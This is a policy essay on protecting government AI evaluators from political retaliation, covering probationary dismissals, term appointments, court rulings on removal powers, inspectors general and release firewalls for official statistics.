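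In December 2025, NIST (2025) advertised for a CAISI research scientist at a salary of $120,579 to $195,200. A higher salary ceiling would help only if the centre also had more money. ABC News reported that CAISI has $10 million a year. With that, it could employ 40 people at $250,000 each in salary and benefits, but would have nothing left for computing. CAISI also takes guest researchers and works with non-profits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Another employer usually pays guest researchers, so they add expertise cheaply, but NIST can end the arrangement without dismissing anyone.

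### The 2025 dismissals of probationary staff

Probation gives an agency time to see whether a new employee can do the job. Before 2025 an agency could dismiss a probationer with a short written notice of what was wrong with her work or conduct. She could appeal to the MSPB only on narrow grounds, such as discrimination based on party politics.

Many of the government's AI specialists were recent hires when Trump returned to office. President Biden's recruitment drive had brought in 250 by October 2024, according to Lawfare, and the AI Safety Institute was little more than a year old. Probation also covered some senior federal workers who had changed jobs within the past year, and they were among the staff dismissed, according to Shane (2025) in *Judge orders return of dismissed probationary workers at VA, DOD*.

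On 20 January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies to list all their probationers, and pointed out that agencies could dismiss them without triggering appeal rights to the Merit Systems Protection Board (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). In mid-February OPM told agencies to dismiss all probationers they hadn't identified as "mission-critical", and sent a template letter that gave the employee's performance as the reason. Agencies dismissed 25,406 people in less than a month.

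An agency head could sometimes save her probationary staff by asking OPM to exempt them. The chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, told OPM that 13 of her 20 probationers were working on a fatal air collision in Washington. An OPM adviser replied that it was "fine to exempt them". This protection depends on a leader who has a good argument and is willing to make it.

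The eventual cuts at NIST were much smaller than those first reported. On 19 February, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that the institute was preparing to dismiss up to about 500 probationers and had already warned some of them verbally. Axios reported that the cuts would gut the AI Safety Institute. On 3 March, the Commerce Department dismissed 73 people at NIST. Of these, 42 worked in offices that implemented the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking, and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025).

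The AI institute's evaluators therefore seem to have survived the mass dismissals, although we don't know publicly how many of its other staff were among the 73. The evaluators spent about two weeks expecting to lose their jobs, with no good way to appeal, and some may have started looking for other jobs.

Figures for the wider workforce are another reason to be cautious about the effect of the dismissals. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), a study by Congress's auditors, found that 19 per cent of probationers left 11 selected agencies in 2025, compared with 15 per cent of all employees. More than two-thirds of the probationers who left did so voluntarily. Some of them may have resigned because they expected to be fired, but the figures don't separate them from people who left for better jobs.

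### What the courts decided

Unions and other groups sued OPM on 19 February. In March, Judge William Alsup ordered six departments, not including Commerce, to offer people their jobs back. The order covered about 16,000 workers, but the Supreme Court blocked it (Bloomberg Government, *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules*, 2025).

Alsup ruled for the unions on 12 September in the *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He held that OPM had no authority to order the dismissals because Congress had given each agency the power to dismiss its own staff. He also found the dismissals arbitrary because the letters gave performance as the reason, though nobody had reviewed it.

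He didn't order reinstatement. He wrote that the Supreme Court had shown it would overrule such orders and that too much time had passed. Many staff had found other work, and some of their old posts no longer existed. He instead told most of the agencies in the case to correct personnel files and send each person a notice saying, "You were not terminated on the basis of your personal performance."

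Even if the ruling stands, it gives evaluators limited protection, because Alsup left agencies free to dismiss staff if they made the decision themselves, avoided OPM's template and otherwise obeyed the law. If the Commerce Department had chosen on its own to dismiss every probationer at the AI institute, the unions would have had a much weaker case.

The government had appealed to the Ninth Circuit by late August 2026. It argued that OPM had acted within its powers, that Alsup lacked jurisdiction and that the workers were "simply out of luck", according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December. The government has some reason for hope because, in an earlier appeal over Alsup's temporary orders, the judges questioned whether the unions should have sued the individual agencies instead of OPM, Bloomberg Law reported.

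Probationary staff dismissed from the Interior and Homeland Security departments are also challenging the MSPB's refusal to hear their cases, in an appeal to the Federal Circuit. They argue that the dismissals were really layoffs, so the agencies should have followed layoff rules and the board should hear their cases. Their lawyers filed the opening brief in July, according to *Fired DHS, Interior probationary workers challenge MSPB ruling* (Doubleday, 2026). If they win, an agency could no longer avoid layoff procedures just by choosing people who are on probation. That would help staff dismissed in mass cuts, but not an evaluator whom a department dismissed individually.

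### Probation since 2025

Under a change Trump made in April 2025, employees lose their jobs when probation ends unless their agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". Previously, they stayed unless the agency acted to remove them. A department can therefore remove a new evaluator by not certifying her. When deciding, it may consider its own needs and goals as well as her work, and CAISI's job adverts warn applicants about this.

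Fedweek reported that in June OPM also dropped the requirement to tell dismissed probationers what they had done wrong, so someone who suspects retaliation now has no official reason for the dismissal to disprove. OPM says most probationers also had nowhere to file an ordinary appeal for more than a year, because Trump's order had disabled the old procedure and OPM hadn't finished a new one.

The new procedure began on 2 September 2026 under OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* (2026). The grounds for appeal are still narrow, but OPM now decides appeals instead of the MSPB. Wagner (2026) reports in *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* that OPM took over layoff appeals in the same set of rules.

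Federal News Network's *OPM tees up more changes for probationary federal employees* (2025) quotes OPM's argument that probation is a critical test of new employees and that agencies need great flexibility during it. That is a good reason not to hold a full trial over every failed probationer, but it doesn't explain why OPM should judge the appeals. The President can fire OPM's director at will, and the director may review any initial decision. A judge has also found that OPM unlawfully ordered 25,000 dismissals.

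One part of the new rules could help AI staff who come from industry. An agency that dismisses someone partly because of something that happened before her appointment must give her detailed written reasons and time to answer. If CAISI hired a former Anthropic engineer into the competitive service and removed her in her fifth month because the White House objected to her old job, she would have a good claim that the agency had to follow this procedure.

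But she would have to prove the real reason, and OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* explains that employees can't demand documents from the agency. Her claim of partisan discrimination would probably fail, because having worked at Anthropic isn't the same as belonging to a political party. If she had an excepted appointment, she normally couldn't use this appeal. The rule doesn't affect separate complaints, such as those to OSC about whistleblower reprisal.

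### Recruitment in London and Brussels

UK AISI recruits by open competition but pays technical staff outside the normal civil service scales. In 2025 it advertised salaries of roughly £65,000 to £145,000. At the top, more than half of the pay was a technical allowance added to an ordinary salary. The maximum is fairly close to CAISI's, even though British officials usually earn much less than American ones. Many of the technical jobs had fixed terms, typically about two years, and the institute also borrowed staff from other employers.

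Unlike US law, UK law treats an employer's failure to renew a fixed-term contract as a dismissal. Once an evaluator has served the qualifying period, she can ask a tribunal to decide whether the department had a fair reason. The end of a project or its funding may count as one. After four years of successive fixed-term contracts, she normally becomes a permanent employee, unless the employer can justify another fixed term.

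The EU AI Office employs permanent officials, temporary agents and contract agents. Permanent officials have to pass a competition that can take a year or more. In 2024, when the Office was new, the Commission advertised for technology specialists as contract agents, whom it can recruit faster. Their basic pay starts at somewhat over €4,000 a month, and many also receive an allowance for moving abroad. Even with the allowance, they earn far less than they would at a leading AI company.

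Contract agents at the Commission can generally stay for six years at most. The Commission also uses temporary agents for specialised or senior work, commonly on contracts of up to four years with one extension of up to two. Both kinds of agent usually have to pass a competition to become permanent. The Commission has wide discretion over renewals, but it must be able to give reasons. The EU's General Court can annul a refusal for a manifest error or a misuse of power.

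An engineer in Brussels who helps build a case against a large company may therefore need her contract renewed while the case is still open. Her permanent colleagues are much harder to remove. The Commission could reduce this difference by putting permanent officials in charge of the most contentious cases, but those officials would still depend on contract staff for much of the technical evidence.

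### Whether renewal gives managers the power to dismiss

Suppose two CAISI evaluators sign the same unwelcome report 20 months after they joined. One has a permanent job and the other has a two-year appointment that CAISI can extend to four years. The department needs a charge, evidence and a penalty that could survive an appeal to remove the permanent employee. It can let the other evaluator's appointment expire four months later without justifying the decision to the MSPB, because US rules don't treat the end of a term as a removal.

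The second evaluator has some recourse, because the board has allowed whistleblowers to challenge a refusal to extend a temporary appointment. But she would have to show that her report or some other disclosure qualified for whistleblower protection. The department could reply that its budget or priorities had changed, and in an AI unit that will often be true.

Control over renewal gives American managers most of the power they lack under the dismissal rules, but they can use it only when an appointment ends. After her first year, a term employee has the same protection against being fired mid-term as a permanent employee, so a department that wanted to remove her in month 13 would have to bring charges or wait for her term to end. But if every evaluator had an appointment of four years or less, a President could replace all of them within one presidential term without dismissing anyone.

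Line managers have good reasons not to let a staff member's appointment lapse. They may need months to find another person who can test a model for hacking skills, and a hiring freeze could stop them from hiring a replacement. A political superior who would prefer a smaller unit doesn't have these reasons to hold back. There is no public case of CAISI letting an appointment lapse because of a finding, but that is only mildly reassuring because a lapsed appointment leaves so little evidence.

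A term appointment may influence what an evaluator writes before anyone decides whether to renew it. If her renewal is due in March, she has a reason to soften a report in January. In her last year, when no extension is possible, she has less to fear from her department but may be looking for work at the companies she tests.

Fixed terms also have advantages. Technical skills go out of date quickly in this field, and a government should be able to close a programme without keeping its staff indefinitely. Some researchers who would never leave a university for a permanent government job will come for two years. Without temporary posts, a unit's staff might be better protected but know less about the newest models.

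### Making the fast routes safer

The most useful change would be for CAISI to offer permanent posts through direct hire. This would keep most of the hiring speed and give evaluators full dismissal protection after probation. The main obstacle is that a department is reluctant to promise long careers in a unit whose budget could disappear next year. CAISI could start with the few people whose findings cause the most trouble, such as those who lead tests of American companies' models.

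Term staff would usually have to compete again for a permanent post, because the adverts for their current jobs offered only temporary ones. Direct hire would make that quick. But a new appointment may bring another year of probation, so an evaluator who gave up a protected term job for it could become easier to remove.

Credit for earlier service would solve that problem. If someone has tested software at the National Security Agency for five years, the government already knows whether she can do the work, so it gains little by treating her as a beginner at CAISI. Federal rules have long allowed some credit, mainly for similar work in the same agency. Extending it to similar work anywhere in government would cost almost nothing. Congress could also count time that fellows and contractors spent in the same unit, though an agency would need proper records of their performance.

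Longer terms give managers fewer chances to decide whether an evaluator stays. A single, non-renewable six-year term would outlast the four-year presidential term in which it began, and would remove the incentive to please anyone for an extension. The department would have to identify weak recruits during the probation year, because after that it would need a good reason to remove them. Many researchers might still leave early by choice.

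Where renewals remain, a panel of technical experts could decide them based on the quality of the person's work. The department could still refuse for lack of money or a change of priorities, but would have to give that reason in writing. Finding the panel would be hard in such a small field, since many qualified people work for the companies concerned or have worked with the evaluator. Changing the default would matter more, so that an appointment continued unless the manager gave the panel, by a set date, reasons to end it. The 2025 probation rules instead made termination the default.

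A guaranteed return to a previous employer makes retaliation less damaging, though it doesn't prevent it. A professor on loan who keeps her university post can publish an unwelcome result knowing she will still have a salary. The same promise from an AI company would create a conflict of interest and normally keep an evaluator from working on that company's models. Universities are safer but not completely safe, because many depend on federal grants, and in 2025 the Trump administration froze research money at several of them. A government angry enough with a borrowed evaluator could pressure her university after she returned.

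## Fixed terms and removal rules for agency heads and inspectors general

Even an evaluator with a permanent post can have her report softened, because her director usually decides what happens to it. The director approves the text, takes the company's calls and signs the appraisals of everyone who worked on the report. If a minister can dismiss the director at will, the director has a reason to ask for milder wording or another month of tests, and the evaluator may never learn why. A director with secure tenure can refuse the minister and keep her job.

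Secure tenure also protects bad leaders. If a director wants to please AI companies, or bullies anyone who brings her alarming results, her staff are better off when somebody above her can remove her quickly. So the rules for choosing leaders matter about as much as the rules for removing them.

### Four devices that people confuse

A fixed term sets the date an appointment ends, but it doesn't prevent an earlier dismissal. The FBI director has a ten-year term, and Trump dismissed James Comey in the fourth year of his. A term still has some effect, because a new President who wants to replace an agency head before her term ends has to remove her openly, whereas most political appointees offer their resignations.

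Under for-cause protection, the President must name a fault to remove an official, and a court can check whether the fault is real and serious enough. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have this protection and serve 14-year terms.

A rule requiring advance notice to the legislature still lets the President remove someone for any reason, but he has to announce and explain the removal first, which delays it and draws public attention.

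Limits on acting heads matter because a President gains much more from dismissing a leader if he can put a loyal replacement in charge the same day. Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, the leader's chief deputy normally takes over. The President can instead choose someone the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a senior employee who has worked in the agency for at least 90 days of the past year. An acting head can usually serve for 210 days, and longer while a nomination is pending. The act covers only posts that need Senate confirmation, so its time limit did not apply when the Commerce Department made the head of NIST the acting director of CAISI.

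The rules on acting heads have helped at least one official whose office had just published an unwelcome report about AI. On 9 May 2025 the US Copyright Office released a draft report concluding that some uses of copyrighted works to train AI models would probably be unlawful. The next day the White House told Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office, that she was fired. The Librarian of Congress appoints the head of the office, and Trump had dismissed the Librarian on 8 May. On 12 May he named Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, as acting Librarian. A federal appeals court found that Trump probably had no power to fill the Librarian's post that way or to fire Perlmutter himself, and let her keep working while she sued. The Supreme Court left that order in place without ruling on the merits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal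 of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

The timing suggests retaliation for the report. But Trump had fired the Librarian the day before the report came out, so he may have wanted control of the whole institution anyway.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

For 90 years, Congress could protect members of commissions such as the FTC from being fired without cause. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He didn't accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds the law allowed.

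On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC's removal protection was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned from the opening words of Article II, which give the executive power to a single President. He argued that the President needs subordinates to carry out the laws and answers to voters for what they do, so he must be able to remove those he no longer trusts. Roberts found the same understanding in the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and in *Myers v. United States* (1926), which had upheld a President's dismissal of a postmaster.

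The obstacle was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), in which the Court had protected an earlier FTC commissioner from removal because it saw the agency as mainly helping Congress and the courts. Roberts wrote that this description was almost fictional even in 1935, and the Court overruled the case.

He also made the practical argument that officials who are free of the President often end up more dependent on Congress, so insulating them doesn't produce government by neutral experts. He quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now on the Court and joined the dissent. An AI safety commission independent of the White House would still need money from a committee whose members may have large data centres in their districts. And if the commission wrongly kept a useful medical model off the market, voters could punish only a President who had no say in the decision.

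That argument is persuasive for an agency that gives orders but weaker for one that only reports measurements. A President who dislikes a test result can govern without firing the person who ran the test. He can ignore the result, dispute it in public or adopt a policy that gives it little weight.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that the Constitution has no provision for removal except by impeachment, and that Congress had been creating agencies like the FTC since 1887. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that dozens of similar agencies have the same kind of protection, which is now legally precarious.

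The majority didn't fully define executive power, but under its working test, an agency exercises that power when it carries out an act of Congress "against private parties". The Court identified three FTC powers that clearly met the test: writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and penalising those that disobey its orders, and suing companies in federal court and choosing which remedies to seek.

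The Court left several questions open. It said that some offices may have no executive power, and cited an earlier decision that described powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as help for Congress. It didn't decide how its ruling applies to the Federal Reserve or to specialised courts such as the Tax Court, or whether Congress can protect inferior officers or ordinary civil servants.

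### *Trump v. Cook*

The Court dealt with the Federal Reserve in a second case that day. In August 2025 William Pulte, who directs the Federal Housing Finance Agency, accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of committing mortgage fraud before she took office. Trump called on her to resign, and within days he sent a letter saying he had removed her. It was the first time in the central bank's 111-year history that a President had tried to fire a governor.

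In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. Roberts, again writing for the Court, held that courts may review a President's claim to have cause for removal, and that the law entitled Cook to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The Court didn't decide whether she had committed fraud, so Trump may still be able to remove her after a proper hearing.

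Roberts rejected the government's view that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or competence would count as cause. The fault has to be serious, and its connection to the governor's duties matters. Otherwise, he wrote, any alleged misstep could provide "a ready pretext" for removal, and governors would consider that risk when voting. An AI official faces the same danger, because a determined opponent can usually find a minor lapse, such as a mistake on an old tax form, an undeclared conference fee or a draft sent to the wrong colleague.

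The Federal Reserve writes rules for banks and punishes those that break them, so it would seem to fail the test in *Slaughter*. Roberts distinguished it on historical grounds, because he saw it as the successor to the national bank that the first Congress chartered in 1791. Congress kept that bank out of the President's control because people feared political manipulation of money. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, wrote in dissent that the two decisions were in "serious tension". It is hard to disagree with her, since politicians could also manipulate other expert bodies for short-term gain.

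The Congressional Research Service suggests that courts may now look for similar founding-era precedents when other agencies defend their removal protections. AI testing has no good precedent, and the closest is probably the standard of weights and measures, which the Constitution empowers Congress to set and NIST now maintains. But for most of the nineteenth century, the office that kept those standards was part of the Treasury, whose Secretary the President could dismiss.

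### Two imaginary AI testing bodies

Suppose Congress creates a five-member AI Measurement Board. Members serve six-year terms, and the President can remove them only for neglect of duty or misconduct. The board tests models that companies choose to submit and publishes the results, but it can't order anyone to do anything.

The board's lawyers would rely on the passage in *Slaughter* about investigative and informative powers. They could argue that the board informs Congress and the public and never acts against a private party. The government would reply that the board spends public money and signs contracts, and that another passage in *Slaughter* endorses describing investigative powers as "quintessentially executive". The removal protection would have a reasonable chance of surviving, but a smaller one if Congress let the board demand unreleased models and punish companies that refused,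 even though compulsory access would make the tests much better.

Board members who win in court could also lose most of their time in office waiting for the decision. The Supreme Court let Trump keep Slaughter out of her job while it considered her case, and it issued its final decision 15 months after he fired her. *Cook* makes it easier for an official to get an order keeping her in office, but only if a judge thinks she will probably win, and nobody can yet be confident of that for members of a testing body.

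Suppose Congress instead creates an AI Safety Commission with the same membership rules and also lets it fine a company $50 million or block the release of a dangerous model. The Court would almost certainly strike down the commissioners' protection from removal. It usually leaves the rest of the law in place, so the commission would keep its power to fine and block. The President would then control a powerful regulator that Congress created on the understanding that it would be independent, and a company that expected to lose a vote could ask the White House to replace a commissioner first.

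Congress could guard against this with a clause that cancels the power to block releases if a court strikes down the members' protection from removal. It would be better to separate the two jobs. The Measurement Board would test models and publish the results, and an ordinary department under the President would decide on fines. The President could then refuse to punish a company, but would have a harder time stopping the public from learning what its model had done.

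Congress could also try protecting a single director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) explains that the President keeps control in that arrangement because the Secretary can override the director and the President can dismiss the Secretary. Judge Nachmanoff's ruling for the disaster agency's former finance chief supports such protection. The protection would keep the director in her job, but she would still have to obey the Secretary, so it would do little to stop the Secretary from suppressing a report.

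### How the inspector general system works

American inspectors general have neither fixed terms nor for-cause protection, so they show how much Congress can achieve with the other safeguards. Each leads an office that audits one department and investigates allegations about it, including retaliation against its staff. The Commerce Department's inspector general covers CAISI.

The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* sets out the rules for inspectors general in the main departments. The President nominates each inspector general, and the Senate confirms them. They must be chosen without regard to party and "solely" for their integrity and ability in fields such as auditing, law or investigations. An inspector general reports to the department head or the head's immediate deputy, but neither may stop an audit or investigation except in a few cases, mainly involving national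 security. Inspectors general can't accept bonuses, so a department head can't use one to reward a lenient report.

Inspectors general also take legal advice from their own counsel or from another inspector general's. A department's general counsel is a political appointee who could otherwise declare an awkward investigation unlawful. Congress funds the main offices through separate budget lines, which makes it harder for a Secretary to move their money elsewhere. If an inspector general objects that the President's budget request would seriously hamper the office, Congress receives the objection with the budget.

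The rules on removal developed in response to particular dismissals. On the day he took office in 1981, Ronald Reagan removed all 15 inspectors general, including acting ones, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The reaction was so negative that later Presidents mostly avoided mass removals of inspectors general when they took office. In 2008 Congress required 30 days' notice, with written reasons, before a removal. In 2020 Trump dismissed Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, who had passed on the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump told Congress little more than that he had lost confidence in Atkinson, and put him on leave for the notice period.

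Congress closed both gaps in 2022. The reasons for a removal must now be detailed and specific to the case. The President generally can't place an inspector general on leave during the 30 days before removal, unless he finds that their presence in the workplace poses a threat. Congress also made the inspector general's deputy the usual acting replacement. The President may choose someone else only from the senior staff of inspector general offices, and must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons for that choice too.

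The law applies these limits when an inspector general "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable" to serve. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the same words in the Vacancies Act cover someone the President has fired. Congress should have stated explicitly that the limits apply after a firing, because that is when a President has most to gain from choosing the replacement.

### The removals of January 2025

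On 24 January 2025, four days after his inauguration, Trump fired, by most counts, 17 inspectors general. *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump* (Cornett, 2025) counts 18 agencies and says that Justice and Homeland Security were the only Cabinet departments to keep theirs. Each of the eight who later sued had received the same two-sentence email, which gave "changing priorities" as the reason. Congress got no notice. Senators asked for an explanation, and CBS News reported that they still had no reply eight months later.

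The eight inspectors general sued in February. Soskin (2025), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, sided with the President, arguing that the Constitution makes removal at will the overwhelming default and that none of the narrow exceptions applied. As a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, he had once been subject to the power he was defending. His argument has some force, because an inspector general can do a lot of damage by misusing subpoena powers and criminal investigators. But the law already let the President remove an inspector general for any reason, as long as he gave it in writing.

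On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate the inspectors general, Government Executive (2025) reported. She reasoned that they couldn't show irreparable harm because Trump could send Congress the proper notice and remove them again 30 days later. She postponed their remaining claims, which were for money, until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare their arguments for a final ruling, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. If she limits compensation to the missing notice period, the government may owe each inspector general about a month's pay.

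The notice rule therefore failed when it was needed. A President who ignores it can remove an official immediately, and the penalty is likely to be small and paid by taxpayers.

By the end of 2025, 29 of all 72 inspector general posts were vacant, including 55 per cent of the 38 that the President fills, according to CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*. CREW is a watchdog group that often sues the administration, but the Partnership for Public Service's *President Trump’s firing of inspectors general threatens government accountability and efficiency* describes the same problem, and put the average vacancy at 477 days in October 2025. The problem partly predates Trump's second administration, as the Treasury Department had been without a confirmed inspector general since 2019.

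Acting inspectors general are more exposed to removal than confirmed ones. In early November 2025, the administration removed the acting inspector general of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which Bill Pulte leads, reportedly in retaliation for trying to provide information, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a Washington think tank. The administration had also cut off money for the council that supports inspectors general across the government. A separate budget line is less useful if the White House can withhold the money.

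Most of the replacement inspectors general the Senate had confirmed by May 2026 had worked in one of Trump's administrations, but his newest nominees generally had experience in an inspector general's office (Government Executive, 2026). One of these nominees, Don Berthiaume, is a career employee chosen for the Justice Department, where he had been acting inspector general until the Vacancies Act forced him to stop in January. In August, the New York Times article *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* (Broadwater, 2026) reported that some of the political appointees were pursuing alleged fraud in the states instead of examining their own departments. One had publicly attacked the governor of California while praising Trump.

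The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that inspectors general in Cabinet departments were completing fewer audits and investigations as they lost staff.

Some inspectors general have continued to do critical work. Steven Stebbins, a career official who was acting inspector general at the Pentagon, completed a very critical report on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss military plans. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* attributes this partly to a request for the investigation from the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Stebbins had almost no formal job security, so support from both parties in Congress probably protected him more than any removal rule did. The same article notes that Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman who became the Labor Department's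 inspector general, investigated the Labor Secretary while she still seemed to be in favour.

### Erika McEntarfer and the statistical agencies

By law, the commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics serves a four-year term "unless sooner removed". The Senate confirmed Erika McEntarfer, a career government economist, by 86 votes to 8 in January 2024. Her term would have run until early 2028.

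On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier figures for May and June by 258,000 jobs in total. Trump announced the same day that he was firing McEntarfer and accused her, without evidence, of rigging the numbers to make him look bad.

Such revisions are routine, though these were unusually large. The bureau surveys about 121,000 employers, many of which reply late, and it recalculates the figures when their answers arrive. The commissioner doesn't collect or calculate the figures and normally sees them only once they are complete. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal "totally groundless". This case is much clearer under the tests for retaliation than that of Collin Burns at CAISI, because the President acted within hours, named the finding as his reason and cited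 no other fault.

Her removal was still probably lawful, because her fixed term came with no for-cause protection or notice rule. Her deputy, William Wiatrowski, a career official who had done the job before, became acting commissioner, so the staff kept a leader who knew how they worked.

On 11 August Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. Economists of various political views objected, some Republican senators were doubtful, and the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September. Wiatrowski was still in charge in January 2026, when Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau. The law had not protected McEntarfer, but the need for Senate confirmation probably saved her staff from a leader who doubted the value of their main product.

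The UK's National Statistician leads the official statistical system and is much more independent of ministers. The Crown appoints the National Statistician on the Prime Minister's advice, after an open civil service competition. The National Statistician sits on the board of the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament rather than to a minister, and is also a civil servant, so the government would have to use employment procedures to end the appointment. A Prime Minister who announced a dismissal because unemployment had risen would face the authority's board, a parliamentary committee and probably an employment claim.

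These safeguards rest partly on custom. In September 2022 a new Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, forced out Tom Scholar, the Treasury's most senior civil servant, within days of taking office. Scholar received a six-figure payment. A government willing to pay and to accept bad headlines could probably force out a National Statistician in the same way.

Ian Diamond resigned as Britain's National Statistician in May 2025, citing his health, after long criticism of the quality of the official labour market survey, which too few people were answering. A government-commissioned review then blamed most of the statistical office's problems on its own management, and the government split Diamond's job in two. There is no public sign that ministers wanted him out because of an unwelcome figure. His case shows that a protected leader can preside over poor work for years, and that governments need some way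 to respond.

### What Congress can still do

*Slaughter* rules out for-cause protection for leaders who regulate companies, and probably rules it out for inspectors general in the main departments. Garvey (2021), in *Congress’s Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*, had concluded that Congress could probably provide it for most of them. Congress still has other tools, including fixed terms that the President can cut short, which the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Congress’s Anti-Removal Power in Action* calls an "anti-removal power". These tools make a dismissal politically harder rather than illegal, and they work only if members of Congress are willing to accept some political backlash.

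Senate confirmation is the best established safeguard. It didn't protect McEntarfer or the inspectors general, but it helped to stop Antoni's appointment. If the director of CAISI had needed confirmation, the White House would have had to choose Burns itself and would presumably have noticed his job at Anthropic before announcing anything. He still wouldn't have got the post, but he wouldn't have moved to Washington for a job that lasted days. The time limit on acting leaders would also have applied after Chris Fall left, giving the administration until about February 2027 to nominate someone. But confirmation is slow, and a small testing unit could easily spend a year without a confirmed leader, as much larger offices have.

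A duty to give 30 days' notice and reasons would have helped McEntarfer a little. She would have stayed until the end of August, a few days before the next jobs report. Trump would have had to put his accusation of rigging in a formal letter, and she could have answered it while still in office. Such a rule already covered inspectors general, but it needed a penalty for violations. Congress could withhold any replacement's pay until it receives the reasons. A court might see that as an indirect limit on removal, but the Senate can achieve much the same result alone by refusing to vote on a successor. It had that chance in 2025 but confirmed a new inspector general for the Department of Veterans Affairs while its own members' letter went unanswered.

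Quorum rules prevent a commission from acting with too few members. If the FTC had needed four of its five commissioners, Trump couldn't have kept the agency working after firing both Democrats. The Congressional Research Service also suggests requiring more than a simple majority for decisions, so that the President's party would need a vote from the other side. These rules make sense for an AI body that fines companies or licenses models, where paralysis at least prevents biased decisions. They would harm one that publishes test results, because a President could stop it from publishing by firing members. The Merit Systems Protection Board's long periods without a quorum hurt the employees waiting for its rulings far more than they hurt the government.

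Successors would have to meet more precise qualifications than inspectors general do now, because a general demand for integrity and ability has excluded hardly anyone. D'Esposito, a former police detective, could claim ability in investigations, but a rule against appointing anyone who had recently held partisan office would have excluded him. Antoni has a doctorate in economics and would have met most academic requirements, but a requirement for several years' work in a statistical agency would probably have ruled him out. For CAISI, Congress could require experience in testing AI systems and reserve the acting post for the centre's senior technical staff. Those rules would have prevented the head of NIST from taking the post as a second job and given the evaluators a full-time leader who understood their work.

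Congress can also make removal protections easier to defend in court by keeping a body's powers narrow. Slaughter would have had a much better case if the FTC had only investigated markets and written reports. The draft bill that would have CAISI license private auditors would broaden the centre's powers without protecting its leader from removal. If Congress wants licensing, it could assign that to another part of the Commerce Department and leave CAISI to test models and publish its findings.

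## Firewalls that protect the release of findings

Even a testing body with no power over companies needs permission to publish, and whoever gives that permission can use it to pressure the staff. A firewall takes that decision away from politicians. Ministers and companies have much less to gain from threatening an evaluator if they cannot change the evaluator's findings, hold them back or see them early.

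Erika McEntarfer's dismissal showed that a firewall doesn't stop anyone from punishing an official after a finding is released, though the punishment is easier to recognise because the public can read the finding. A firewall also protects only findings that already exist, so no release rule will catch an evaluator who chooses an easier test or milder wording out of fear.

### How the US jobs report comes out

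The best-developed firewalls protect economic statistics, because traders could profit from seeing them early and a government might want to delay a bad figure until after an election. In the US, the main rules are in Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, which the President's budget office, OMB, issued in 1985.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its release dates well ahead, so it can't postpone a report without people noticing. The monthly jobs report, for example, usually comes out at 8:30 on a Friday morning. Keeping to the schedule still depends on funding. The bureau never produced an unemployment rate for October 2025 because nobody collected the data during that autumn's government shutdown.

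While staff prepare the figures, only people who need them for the work may see them. The bureau then gives the finished figures to the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, who informs the President, normally the afternoon before release. Other officials can get them at most 30 minutes before release, under conditions they have agreed to. Early readers can prepare a response but can't edit the numbers.

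Career staff issue the report. Directive No. 4, from 2008, requires them to describe the data neutrally, and politicians must put their own interpretation in a separate statement. Politicians must also wait before commenting. A 1985 directive set the wait at an hour, and in 2019 OMB moved to cut it to 30 minutes.

The system is less secure than it sounds. On the evening of 8 January 2026, President Trump posted a chart containing job figures due out the next morning, and the White House called the disclosure inadvertent. The lapse was serious for the markets but mattered less for the statisticians, because the figures were already final and nobody could use early access to change them.

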